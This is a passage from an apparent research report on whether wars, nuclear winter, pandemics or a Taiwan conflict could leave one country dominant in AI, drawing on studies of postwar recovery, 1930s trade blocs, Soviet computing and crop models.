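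*The economic consequences of war* (Chupilkin and Kóczán, 2022) uses a larger set of almost 400 wars. It compares each country with a weighted mix of countries at peace that had similar income, population and growth before the war, whereas earlier research often measured recovery against a country's own prewar trend. Five years after a war, 27 percent of losers and 7 percent of winners still had significantly lower output per head than their comparison group. The location of the fighting mattered about as much, with shares of 22 percent after wars on a country's own territory and 3 percent after wars elsewhere. In 1945 the United States was in the better-off group on both counts, as a winner whose territory had seen little fighting.

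Output can also recover before population and capital do. Chupilkin and Kóczán found that five years after a war on home territory, populations were about 4 percent smaller and capital stocks about 9 percent smaller than in the comparison countries. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's *Transition Report 2022-23* found that populations were often still smaller after 25 years.

Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), who studied conflicts since the Second World War for the International Monetary Fund, report the least hopeful results. Output in the average country where fighting took place fell by about 7 percent over five years, and the loss remained after ten. Where peace lasted, people went back to work, but investment and productivity stayed low. Most of these conflicts were civil wars, many in poor countries, so they are a weaker guide to a war that damaged the United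 States or China. The finding of recovery within a generation is more relevant to an advanced industrial country.

If a war ruined one AI power and the other completed the AI transition in ten years, even a recovery within a generation might come too late to matter. A large nuclear war could also do more harm than almost anything in these studies. In the worst cases in Chupilkin and Kóczán's data, output per head fell by 40 to 70 percent.

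But a country can rebuild one industry long before it recovers as a whole. The Manhattan Project cost well under 1 percent of American output over the same years. The Soviet economy in 1945 was less than a quarter the size of the American one. If a similar program had similar real costs there, it would have taken one or two percent of Soviet output a year.

### Whether an AI lead would last longer

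The comparison with 1945 is weakest in its starting condition, that one major power was left undamaged. The United States came through the Second World War intact because the fighting was elsewhere and its enemies had no weapons that could seriously damage its industry. In a nuclear war today, the leading AI powers would probably be targets. A pandemic, or a nuclear war that one leading AI power stayed out of, could come closer to repeating 1945.

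If a catastrophe spared one leader, its rivals' progress would depend heavily on whether they still had working data centers. AI is easier to copy than a bomb. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, but Soviet engineers then needed four years to make the plutonium and build the weapon. A stolen model is ready to run. Rivals are also much closer today, since Chinese models are only months behind American ones. A rival that kept its computing power could probably end an AI monopoly in well under four years.

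A rival that lost its chips would be much worse off than the Soviet Union was. Soviet engineers could make everything they needed once they had uranium. A country cut off from today's suppliers would first have to build its own substitutes for ASML's machines and the other chokepoints. This is probably the best reason to expect an AI lead to last longer than the atomic monopoly did. But the leader would need a working chip supply of its own, or at least enough existing chips to stay ahead.

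An AI lead might also widen by itself, as it does in many of Sytsma's runs. Each year of delay would then leave the damaged country further behind. By contrast, the atomic bomb did not make the American economy grow faster. American output was about the same in 1950 as in 1945, and the Soviet Union's task in 1949 was much the same as it had been in 1945.

The outcome also depends on how far a rival has to catch up. The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in 1949 but kept its lead in numbers for many years. CNDP lists 1,005 American weapons against 50 Soviet ones in 1952, and 20,434 against 1,605 in 1960. Yet American leaders grew steadily more reluctant to risk a war, because even a few bombs could destroy cities. Nobody knows whether the same would be true of AI. If a second-rate AI system could do enough damage to deter an attack, unipolarity would end long before the rival caught up.

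The leading AI power might, however, find it easier to stop a rival than Truman would have. Stopping the Soviet nuclear program would have meant bombing cities and probably fighting a land war in Europe. An AI power might be able to stop a weakened rival by hacking its data centers or refusing to sell it chips. A government unwilling to kill millions of people might be willing to take those steps, so the political restraint of the 1940s may not carry over.

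The McMahon Act suggests how a leading country could create competitors without meaning to. Britain had helped build the bomb and might have been content for longer if it had kept a share in the American program, though it would still have wanted independence. After a catastrophe, a country that kept its best AI from its allies would give them a similar reason to build their own, provided they could still get the chips.

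## Trade blocs and closed economies after earlier shocks

The Great Depression split the world economy without damaging its factories, ports or railways. Jacks and Novy (2019) found in *Trade blocs and trade wars during the interwar period* that world output fell by 10 percent between 1929 and 1932, and the volume of world exports by 49 percent. Trade then grew again, but the leading powers did more of it with their own colonies and dependents. This is probably the best-documented case of a worldwide shock pushing the world towards fragmentation, though trade between the blocs never came close to stopping.

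### The British, German and Japanese blocs

Britain had kept its tariffs low for most of the time since the mid-nineteenth century. In September 1931 it left the gold standard, under which governments fixed their currencies' value in gold. Many of its trading partners left too and tied their currencies to the pound, forming what became the sterling area. Britain began raising tariffs within weeks. Microeconomic Insights' *The impact of protection on trade* describes a 50 percent tariff in November on many manufactured goods from outside the British Empire, and a general tariff of 10 percent the following February. At a conference in Ottawa in the summer of 1932, Britain promised Canada, Australia and its other self-governing dominions that their goods would stay exempt.

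Germany was short of gold and foreign currency. It made agreements with countries in central and southeastern Europe under which a clearing office in Berlin offset each country's sales to Germany against its purchases from it. Germany paid in Reichsmarks, which its partners could spend on little except German goods. Japan already ruled Korea and Taiwan, and it conquered Manchuria in 1931 and 1932.

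The League of Nations measured how far trade had moved. De Bromhead, Fernihough and colleagues, in *When Britain Turned Inward*, reproduce its figures:

| Country | Bloc partners | Share of imports, 1929 | Share of imports, 1938 | Share of exports, 1929 | Share of exports, 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | British Empire and Commonwealth | 30% | 42% | 44% | 50% |
| France | French colonies and territories | 12% | 26% | 19% | 28% |
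| Germany | Southeastern Europe and Latin America | 17% | 28% | 13% | 25% |
| Japan | Korea, Taiwan, Manchuria and the rest of China | 26% | 45% | 35% | 63% |
| United States | Philippines | 3% | 5% | 2% | 3% |

Japan came closest to a closed bloc, but in 1938 it still bought more than half of its imports from outside it. Germany bought almost three quarters of its imports from outside its sphere. The Soviet Union came much nearer to autarky. Exports from the territory of the Russian Empire fell by 99.8 percent between 1913 and 1923, after a world war, a revolution and a civil war. The Soviet government then made self-reliance a policy.

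Outside the Soviet Union, governments mostly raised barriers to protect jobs, prices and gold reserves. Jacks and Novy found few cases of one country retaliating against another. *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression*, by Eichengreen and Irwin (2009), finds that countries that stayed on the gold standard restricted trade more than those that left it. They would not let their currencies fall, so they cut imports directly. After shutting out nearly everyone, governments negotiated exceptions with favored partners. The world could likewise split into unplanned blocs after a catastrophe if each government closed its markets in the emergency and reopened them first to its friends.

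By 1937 world exports had risen 82 percent from their low point, to within about 7 percent of their 1929 level. But 63 percent of the country pairs in Jacks and Novy's data still traded less with each other in 1938 than in 1929.

### How much of the shift came from policy

Britain already traded heavily with its empire in 1929, so some of the later increase might have happened without the tariffs. To estimate how much, economists usually start with the gravity model, in which two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. They then check whether members of a bloc trade more with each other than the model predicts.

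Eichengreen and Irwin (1995), in *Trade Blocs, Currency Blocs and the Reorientation of World-Trade in the 1930s*, examined trade among 34 countries in 1928, 1935 and 1938. Commonwealth countries already traded unusually heavily with each other in 1928, before Britain raised its tariffs, and continued to do so in the 1930s. Eichengreen and Irwin therefore attributed much of the regional pattern to long-standing commercial and financial ties.

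De Bromhead and colleagues reached a different conclusion with more detailed data. They recorded Britain's annual imports of 258 goods from 42 countries between 1924 and 1938, along with the tariff or quota on each good from each country. They estimated how readily British buyers switched suppliers when relative prices changed, then used an economic model to work out what Britain would have imported if it had kept its 1930 trade policy.

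Britain's tariffs and quotas explained only about a quarter of the fall in its imports between 1929 and 1933, and falling incomes explained most of the rest. But the tariffs and quotas explained 77 percent of the rise in the Empire's share of those imports between 1930 and 1933. That share rose from 27 to 39 percent between 1930 and 1935, and without the change in policy it would have reached only 31 percent. In 1938, policy still accounted for more than half of the shift.

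De Bromhead and colleagues also tested whether the level of detail affected the result. When they lumped all goods together and used an average tariff, as earlier researchers had, tariffs seemed to explain 13 percent of the shift towards the Empire. When they analysed the 258 goods separately, tariffs alone explained 51 percent. An average tariff hides differences between suppliers. For example, Britain taxed Danish butter but let New Zealand's in free. This is a good reason to prefer the later estimate, although it covers only one country.

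Jacks and Novy support part of the older view. They used yearly data for 53 countries from 1920 to 1939 and found that trade within the Commonwealth had been growing unusually strong since the early 1920s, with a sharper rise after 1931. They think Britain wanted safer supplies after the shortages of the First World War. In 1921, for instance, it put tariffs on "key" goods for national security, including optical glass, magnets and tungsten. The trend is less certain than it looks on a graph, because the yearly estimates are too imprecise for a statistical test to rule out no change.

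These findings are compatible if older ties mostly determined who joined a bloc and policy determined how far its members turned inward. In that case, today's alliances would be a fair guide to which countries would end up together after a catastrophe. One of the sharpest changes of trade policy in modern history moved about 8 percent of Britain's imports from foreign to imperial suppliers in five years, so a fragmented outcome would require something much more drastic.

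The design of a bloc affects outsiders too. In *Trade Blocs, Currency Blocs and the Disintegration of World Trade*, an earlier version of their study, Eichengreen and Irwin (1993) found that Commonwealth preferences increased trade among members without reducing their trade with others. The German system of currency controls and clearing agreements cut trade with outsiders and created no extra trade to offset the loss. A bloc held together by lower tariffs could therefore let a rival buy machines or hire engineers, while one that controlled every payment might not.

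### What war does to trade

War breaks trading relationships much more abruptly than tariffs do. The economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor used the gravity model to measure war's effect on trade between pairs of countries from 1870 to the 1990s. They recorded whether the two countries were fighting each other, or whether one was at war and the other neutral. They tracked each pair for ten years after the war ended to see how long the effects lasted.

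Trade between enemies fell by roughly 80 percent or more during a war and took most of a decade to recover. Trade between a country at war and a neutral one fell by about a tenth, and that effect also lasted for years. The smaller loss matters because most countries have many more neutral partners than enemies. If a country does a fifth of its trade with an enemy and the rest with neutrals, losing 80 percent of the first and 10 percent of the second would reduce its total trade by 16 percent and 8 percent respectively.

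The First World War cut off some trade and redirected the rest. Exports from the United States and Canada to Germany were among the largest trade flows in the world in 1913. By 1918 they had fallen to zero, while American and Canadian exports to Britain had more than doubled. American and Japanese firms also took over markets in Latin America and Asia that European firms could no longer supply, and Europe's share of world exports fell from 60 percent in 1910 to 39 percent in 1920.

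Yet most of this was temporary. World exports grew by 82 percent between 1921 and 1929, faster than in any comparable period since 1870, and Europe's share recovered to 54 percent. Trade boomed after a war that killed millions of people and ruined much of northern France, but split into blocs after a depression that caused no physical destruction. The amount of destruction evidently does little to predict whether countries will go on trading.

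A temporary break in trade could still last long enough to affect the AI transition. If the United States and China fought a war and their trade took ten years to recover, each would have to build or find substitutes for whatever it had bought from the other. By the time trade recovered, each might have its own suppliers and little reason to switch back. Glick and Taylor's estimate for neutral countries is more hopeful for the AI supply chain, since losing a tenth of their trade would leave most of it intact. But the estimate averages over all goods, and governments at war are far more likely to interfere with shipments of advanced chips than of coffee.

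### Pandemics and export bans

The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people, but its effect on trade is hard to isolate because it struck at the end of a world war. World exports in 1920 were about the same as in 1906, which the war can easily explain. Some governments closed their borders against the disease. Australia quarantined arriving ships, and the American governor of eastern Samoa kept the influenza out, while Western Samoa let an infected ship land and lost about a fifth of its people. These measures were temporary, and the lasting restrictions of the period, such as the American immigration laws of 1921 and 1924, had mainly other causes. The boom of the 1920s concealed any lasting damage the influenza did to trade.

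Records of the COVID-19 pandemic are much better. *Trade policy responses to the COVID-19 pandemic crisis* (Evenett, Fiorini and colleagues, 2022) tracked new trade rules on food and medical goods week by week in 2020. Governments had six export restrictions on medical goods in force in mid-February, 49 a month later and 126 by mid-May. Many governments restricted exports and made importing easier at the same time, since both increased domestic supplies of masks and medicines.

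Evenett and colleagues estimated that export bans covered 40 percent of world exports of personal protective equipment, such as masks and gowns, and would have raised its price by almost 18 percent. They calculated this from trade patterns before the pandemic, not from the prices hospitals paid. For medical goods as a whole, the estimated increase was about 3 percent.

How long the restrictions lasted varied widely. The European Union lifted its controls in less than 100 days. France and Germany kept their national controls only briefly, while Belgium and Italy kept theirs much longer. Evenett and colleagues analyzed 645 trade measures, including ones that eased trade, and found that 284 had no end date.

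Governments eventually removed most of the export restrictions they imposed during the pandemic. According to *Unrepealed trade restrictive measures worth $1.5tr imposed on world imports* in The Guardian (Nigeria), members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had introduced 117 such restrictions by October 2021, and 45 were still in force. This count is narrower than that of Evenett and colleagues, who included many measures that governments had not reported. The WTO found that 27 remained a year later, and its *Report on G20 Trade Measures* (2023) counted 21 in May 2023. By then the G20, a group of large economies, had lifted 83 percent of its restrictions.

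Export restrictions connected with the war in Ukraine were slower to disappear. Between the start of the war and late 2022, governments introduced 78 restrictions on food, animal feed and fertilizer, and 58 were still in place at the end of that period, according to Freight News' *Export restrictions outpace import restrictions in latest WTO report*. The WTO counted 63 restrictions on such goods in May 2023. The war was still going on, though, whereas the worst of the pandemic had passed.

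It seems that countries tend to close their borders quickly in a pandemic and reopen them once the shortage ends. That is some reason to expect a pandemic to do less lasting damage to trade between the AI powers than a war would. But COVID-19 killed well under 1 percent of the world's population, and factories could soon make more masks. If a severe pandemic left chip plants without skilled staff, the shortage of chips might last many years, and so might the export bans. People also move less freely than goods in a pandemic. China kept its borders largely closed to foreign visitors until January 2023, and chip plants depend on visits from their suppliers' engineers.

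### What the Soviet bloc could build

The Soviet Union and its allies in Eastern Europe came closest to being a large, technically advanced bloc that had to develop computers with little outside help. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee that agreed on lists of goods its members would not sell to communist countries. Computers and chipmaking equipment were on the lists for most of the Cold War, much as advanced chips are on American control lists for China today. The limits loosened as older machines became common, and governments granted exceptions, but they still blocked some sales. In 1977, for example, the American government refused to let Control Data Corporation sell the Soviet Union one of its fastest computers.

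Soviet engineers were at first not far behind American ones in computing. In 1951 Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev completed one of the first electronic computers in continental Europe. His BESM-6, which went into production in the late 1960s, could perform about a million operations per second, roughly a third of the speed of the fastest American machine of 1964. The Soviet Union was further behind in the number of computers, with perhaps a tenth as many as the United States in 1970. Its factories also made many different models that could not run each other's programs.

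Between 1967 and 1969 the Soviet government and its allies decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same software. Thousands of programs already existed for it, so the bloc would not have to write its own. Lebedev and others objected that copying would leave Soviet computing permanently behind the West. Some of them preferred to work with the British company ICL, which was willing to cooperate. Because IBM would not cooperate, the engineers had to work from published manuals and whatever machines they could obtain.

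The allies divided up the work. Bulgaria specialized in disk drives, for instance, and East Germany built one of the more successful processors. The first copies appeared in 1972, about seven years after IBM delivered the originals, when IBM was already selling the next generation. The bloc's version of that generation followed in the late 1970s, again six or seven years late. A Soviet copy of the 1981 IBM personal computer went into production in 1986.

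The lag was fairly steady in years, but it was still expensive because computers improved so fast. If the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every two years, a bloc six years behind got an eighth as much for its money. The copies were also scarcer and broke down more often than the originals.

East Germany tried hardest to catch up in chips. In 1988 its engineers presented the country's leader, Erich Honecker, with a working sample of a one-megabit memory chip, only two or three years after Japanese firms began selling theirs in quantity. But East Germany never managed to mass-produce it, and even its simpler memory chips cost many times the world price to make. The program cost billions of marks in a country of about 16 million people. A closed bloc may be able to make a single example of nearly anything, but making millions of them cheaply takes a network of suppliers, which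 East Germany could not reproduce.

Lebedev's warning about copying was probably only part of the explanation. Japanese firms such as Fujitsu and Hitachi also built computers that ran IBM's software, and by the early 1980s they were among IBM's strongest competitors. They could buy Western equipment, license Western patents and sell worldwide. They also had to satisfy customers, while Soviet factories mainly had to meet production targets. The comparison suggests that copying doesn't have to keep a country behind, but it can't separate the effects of the embargo from those of central planning. A market economy cut off from its suppliers might do better than the Soviet bloc did.

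The Soviet Union did keep pace where it needed only a few machines and the government would pay almost anything for them, as with nuclear weapons, rockets and missile-defense computers. It also did well in fields that needed little equipment. Leonid Levin discovered NP-completeness, a central idea in theoretical computer science, independently of the American-born Stephen Cook, who published it in 1971. Levin's paper came out in 1973, and Western researchers took years to appreciate it. The Soviet program Kaissa won the first world computer chess championship in 1974, running on a British computer.

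Advanced AI needs both good ideas and enormous numbers of chips. Judging by the Soviet record, an isolated bloc might match its rivals in ideas and still fall far behind in training large models. That record may even overstate what an isolated bloc could do, because the Soviet bloc was never completely cut off. Its scientists read Western journals, its spies stole designs and equipment on a large scale, and it always had a more advanced industry to copy. If a catastrophe left several ruined blocs with no contact between them, none would have that help.

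### How far these cases apply

All of these examples involved much less destruction than a large nuclear war would. In the 1930s the ships, ports and banks that trade depended on were still there, but governments chose to restrict trade. After a nuclear war, trade might stop because nobody could load a ship or guarantee a payment. That could produce a fragmented outcome even without hostility between the survivors. The break in trade could also end sooner than the restrictions of the 1930s did, since a region that can't feed itself has a stronger reason to reopen its ports than Britain had to buy foreign manufactures in 1932.

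The trade blocs of the 1930s may tell us more about what governments do before a catastrophe than about what they do after one. The British, German and Japanese blocs all existed before the Second World War began, although people often blame the war for dividing the world economy. Expecting a war was a reason to form a bloc, since a country that relies on an enemy's goods can't fight for long. Some contemporaries also thought the blocs had helped to cause the war. In 1935 the economist Folke Hilgerdt warned that trade confined to pairs of countries would make raw materials harder to get and lead to an "intensified fight for influence" over the places that produced them.

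The period after 1945 fits this explanation. Within a few years of the most destructive war in history, the United States, Western Europe and Japan were lowering tariffs and trading more freely with each other. Trade between that group and the Soviet bloc stayed small because each side expected to have to fight the other. If a catastrophe ended the rivalry between the main AI powers, for example by leaving one of them unable to compete, trade might recover as it did in the West. If they still feared each other, they would have a reason to keep their economies separate even after their ports had reopened. This inference rests on a few cases, some of which have other explanations, such as Kindleberger's argument that the 1930s lacked a country willing to lead.

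Jacks and Novy note that manufactured goods made up only 43 percent of world exports between the wars but make up the great majority today, and that their parts often cross several borders before final assembly. They expect this to limit how far the world could split into American and Chinese blocs. A bloc that lost access to ASML's chip-printing machines could not switch suppliers the way a government in the 1930s could switch from Argentine to Canadian wheat.

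## Models of who is damaged by nuclear war, pandemic or a war over Taiwan

A catastrophe that destroyed nearly all of China's production would reduce world output by about a sixth and leave the United States without a close rival in AI. One that halved every country's output would reduce world output three times as much but leave the ranking of countries unchanged. Estimates of the damage to each country are therefore more useful here than worldwide totals. Researchers have made such estimates for harvests, food imports and GDP, but hardly any for data centers or AI research, so the effects on AI have to be inferred.

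### From burning cities to failed harvests

When a nuclear weapon explodes over a city, its heat ignites flammable material, sometimes kilometers away, and its blast wrecks buildings, which starts more fires. If there is enough fuel and the weather is right, the fires may merge into a firestorm, whose hot air carries soot upward.

The damage from soot depends heavily on how high it rises. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, explains that rain and settling clear soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly. In the stratosphere, above the weather, soot can stay for years and absorb sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground. Temperatures and rainfall then drop, and crops fail.

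The amount of soot depends partly on the size of the war. The review proposes that future models use wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, plus a single explosion. Some older studies assumed a country would fire its whole arsenal, but according to the review, it is more likely to fire about half. Most existing models of a war between the United States and Russia start from 150 million tonnes of soot. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) found in two climate models that this much soot would cool the Earth's surface by more than 8°C on average.

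The best-known estimate of how nuclear war would affect the food supply comes from Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues. Their 2022 study, described in Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, simulated the weather after six nuclear wars, fed the results into models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many calories would be left for people to eat. In the smallest war, between India and Pakistan, 5 million tonnes of soot cut the world's calorie production by 7 percent. In the largest war between the same countries, 47 million tonnes cut it by up to 50 percent. A war between the United States and Russia cut it by 90 percent within three to four years. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, the study estimated that over 2 billion people would die from a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion from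 one between the United States and Russia.

In the model by Xia's team, countries far from the equator suffered most because their growing seasons are already short. Britain lost more of its food than India did. Australia could feed itself on wheat even after the worst war. France did fairly well in the smaller wars, but only because the model assumes that every country would stop exporting food, which left France with the crops it now sells abroad. The study is therefore not evidence of whether a nuclear war would end the food trade.

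Other researchers think famine on this scale may be avoidable. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* examines the same 150 million tonnes of soot and finds that these two measures could reduce the famine. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review of this research, concludes that doing nothing would lead to widespread famine and that a fast, large response could prevent it. Nobody has worked out whether inaction or such a response is more likely.

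Newer work on crops suggests the harm would last about as long as many people expect the AI transition to take. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* finds that maize production would fall by 7 to 80 percent, depending on the war, and take 7 to 12 years to recover. *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, May 2026) reports the first test of staple crops in chambers that imitate a nuclear winter. Wheat, canola and potatoes produced usable yields in tropical conditions, but in temperate conditions the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The crop models behind current estimates leave out this kind of collapse, so if the result holds up in fields, they may underestimate the losses in the United States, Europe and northern China.

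### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

Two groups of scientists used the same climate model to study a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and only one found a nuclear winter. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the disagreement to the groups' different assumptions about the fires and the soot they produced.

The skeptics work at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated a war in which each side exploded fifty roughly Hiroshima-sized weapons. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, as earlier studies had, they got cooling similar to what those studies found. When they modeled the fires themselves, the fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, and nearly all of it stayed below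 about 12 kilometers, where the weather could remove it. The cooling was much weaker, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

Alan Robock, a climate scientist who worked on the earlier studies, and his colleagues objected that the simulated city had too little to burn and too much wind. They also said the simulation was too short and left out the heat released when clouds form, which helps smoke rise. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos group ran more cases with different amounts of fuel and defended its wind speed and the length of its simulations. It agreed that the effect of clouds needed more research and that its simulated fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

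That argument may be right about Karachi but apply poorly to American suburbs full of wooden houses. A war between the largest nuclear powers would also involve many more weapons, and bigger ones. The Los Alamos result is therefore better evidence about South Asia than about the wars that would damage the leading AI powers directly.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that since the 1980s scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly expected severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly have not. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their judgment, although he accepts that many of the uncertainties are real. The National Academies did not choose between the two groups. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

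*Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) uses a climate model new to nuclear war research to simulate the release of between 12 and 24 million tonnes of soot over the United States and Russia. More than two thirds of the soot never rose above about 15 kilometers and was gone within a year. But the rest cooled the planet for over a decade, although with 12 million tonnes the first summer was slightly warmer than normal. Doubling the soot more than tripled the average cooling in years 6 to 15, from 0.17 to 0.62°C, because thicker soot absorbs more heat and rises higher. A moderate error in estimating the soot from fires could therefore cause a large error in the predicted cooling.

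The amount of soot affects which countries end up strongest, as well as how many people die. Blast and fire damage only the countries under attack, but soot in the stratosphere spreads around the world and also damages harvests in countries that stayed out of the war. If Los Alamos is right, a great power that stayed out could emerge nearly intact, as the United States did in 1945, but if Xia's team is right, every great power might be damaged.

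### Food trade and industry afterwards

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) assumes that food trade continues rather than stops. It starts with the 2022 trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans between countries, then reduces each country's exports in proportion to its lost harvest. A country that lost 30 percent of its wheat harvest would export 30 percent less wheat to each customer.

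The main case modeled was a war between India and Pakistan that produced 37 million tonnes of soot. Most countries lost between half and all of their food imports. The worst harvest failures were in the United States, Canada and Russia, thousands of kilometers from the fighting, and Australia became the only large wheat exporter left. Removing the United States and Russia from trade, as if a war had destroyed them, made little further difference to most countries' food imports, because the two had so little left to sell.

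Jehn and colleagues also sorted countries into groups that trade mostly with each other. With 37 million tonnes of soot, the wheat trade groups of nearly half of all countries changed, and Russia's group spread across the Balkans and most of North Africa. With 47 million tonnes, many countries lost most of their suppliers outside their group, and most of their remaining imports came from within it. Of these models, this one comes closest to showing a catastrophe splitting the world into blocs.

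The rule about exports is probably too generous, since a government short of food would feed its own people before exporting any, and governments restricted exports in 2020 over much smaller shortages. But the model also does not allow countries to find new suppliers. The real outcome may fall between this model's and Xia's, closer to Xia's if the shortage is severe.

Harvest losses are also only a weak guide to losses in chip production. Countries under attack would lose much of their industry, and *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* notes that this would reduce the supply of fertilizer and pesticides, further reducing harvests. A country that escaped attack might cope much better. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a scenario in which the United States loses all its farming and foreign trade but none of its people or buildings. It suggests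 that large food reserves would give the country time to respond, and that it might keep most of its industry running because its economy is so varied. Advanced chips would probably be an exception, because so much of their supply chain is abroad.

### Nuclear war and the leading AI powers

The United States and China, the two leaders in AI, are among the countries most likely to fight a large nuclear war. If they fought each other, each would have strong reasons to attack the other's power plants, ports and military command. Each country's data centers would then depend on whatever infrastructure survived. The world's largest cluster of data centers is in northern Virginia, near Washington.

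Some chokepoints in the chip supply chain are also in danger. ASML's headquarters in the Netherlands is about 35 kilometers from Volkel, an air base where the United States is widely believed to keep nuclear bombs. A war between Russia and NATO could therefore stop the production of advanced chip-printing machines for everyone, including China, even if it stayed neutral.

If the soot were heavy, a neutral China would also have to feed over a billion people through years of poor harvests. It could no longer count on buying foreign chips or machines. Any AI lead it gained would be safest if the war wrecked American cities without producing much soot and China's own chip industry were good enough by then.

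A war between India and Pakistan would leave every leading data center standing, but it could still affect the AI powers by reducing their food production. Ross cites a study that found such a war would substantially reduce China's rice production for ten years. The United States would also lose much of its harvest, but it could feed people the large amount of grain it now gives to animals. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that damage to the ozone layer would also cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. These deaths would be far too few to alter the balance between the three countries.

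### Pandemics

A pandemic kills workers and leaves their machines intact. Economists often approximate a country's output as K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is machines and buildings and L is labor. If a disease killed a fifth of all workers, output would fall by only about 14 percent, because each survivor would have more equipment to work with.

The formula also suggests that a pandemic would have to be very lopsided to change who leads. Suppose the leader has twice the follower's output, and the disease kills 10 percent of the leader's workers and 30 percent of the follower's. The leader's output falls by 7 percent and the follower's by 21 percent. The leader then has about 2.4 times the follower's output, a much smaller change than a nuclear war that damaged only one side would cause.

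COVID-19 followed this pattern on a small scale. In 2020 China closed its borders and kept the virus mostly under control. Its economy grew by about 2 percent that year, while the American economy shrank by about 2 percent. By 2022 lockdowns were slowing China's economy. Neither country gained a lasting advantage, and their ranking in AI did not change.

The arithmetic depends on survivors being able to do the jobs of those who died. That is a reasonable assumption for a warehouse but not for a chip plant, whose engineers take years to train. The deaths of a few thousand such engineers in Taiwan and the Netherlands could delay every AI developer, though the loss would still affect them all fairly equally.

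Three things could make the damage more uneven.

**Vaccines.** By the end of 2021, most people in rich countries had received a COVID-19 vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. The United States, China and several European countries had their own vaccines, so the largest gap was not between the AI powers. In another pandemic it could be, if only one of them could make an effective vaccine and kept it for its own people. A government that deliberately released a disease might have vaccinated its own population first.

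A country that kept a disease out completely would lose almost nobody to it. Small islands managed to keep disease out in 1918, but a large trading economy would find it much harder.

**Power and transport.** If enough workers died or refused to leave home, electricity and deliveries would fail, and losses would grow much faster than the formula predicts. Jehn and colleagues list extreme pandemics, solar storms and cyberattacks among the possible causes of a worldwide loss of infrastructure. In their model of such a loss, most countries' wheat imports fell by 20 to 30 percent, and most countries kept the same trading partners. Russia lost less of its harvest than other big exporters because its farms use less fertilizer.

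This gives some reason to expect symmetric damage, but the model assumes that production of fuel, fertilizer and pesticides stops everywhere. In a real pandemic, the grid might fail in one country and keep working in another. A country that kept its electricity could continue training AI while its rivals' data centers were shut down. This seems the most plausible way for a disease to leave one AI power.

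A pandemic late in the AI transition would favor whichever country had automated more of its research, as long as it still had enough people to run its power plants.

### A war over Taiwan

Bloomberg Economics has published the most detailed estimates of what a war over Taiwan would cost. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* reports Bloomberg's February 2026 figures for a war in which China invades and the United States intervenes.

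| Economy | Estimated loss of GDP in the first year |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% |
| South Korea | 23% |
| Japan | 14.7% |
| China | 11% |
| European Union | 10.9% |
| India | 8% |
| United States | 6.6% |
| United Kingdom | 6.1% |
| World | 9.6% ($10.6 trillion) |

In September 2026 the head of the American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy, said that a conflict over Taiwan could cost more than the Second World War (Focus Taiwan, *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's*, 2026). That is possible in dollars, because the world economy is much larger now. But France and Italy each lost more than a third of their output between 1938 and 1945, and in Bloomberg's estimates only Taiwan would lose a comparable share.

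If the losses in the table were exactly right, American output would rise by only about 5 percent relative to China's. Later figures from Bloomberg Economics remove most of that advantage. Leonard (2026), in *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem*, reports that Germany would lose about 14 percent of its GDP, roughly twice as much as either the United States or China. By this measure, the two main AI powers would suffer about equally, and some of the worst losses would fall on their trading partners. Bloomberg estimated in 2024 that a blockade would cost $5 trillion, half as much as a war, according to MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024).

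GDP leaves out much of what matters for AI. Bloomberg's February estimates exclude the effects of lower AI investment and of shortages of critical minerals from China. The larger loss for AI developers would be TSMC's chip plants, which those in both countries rely on to different degrees.

In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace Taiwan's contract chipmaking. Three years looks optimistic, because TSMC's first advanced plant in Arizona took more than four years to go from announcement in May 2020 to volume production in late 2024, even with Taiwanese engineers and every foreign supplier available to help. After a war, many companies would be trying to build such plants at the same time, and all of them would need machines from ASML.

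When two sides lose a shared supplier, the side that was buying more loses more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader has 10 units of computing power and adds 10 a year, all from Taiwan, while the follower has 2 units and adds 1 a year, half of it from Taiwan. After three years of peace, the leader would have 40 units and the follower 5, a ratio of eight to one. If Taiwan's plants stopped, the leader would still have 10 after three years and the follower would have 3.5, a ratio of less than three to one. A war could therefore narrow an American lead without helping China make more chips.

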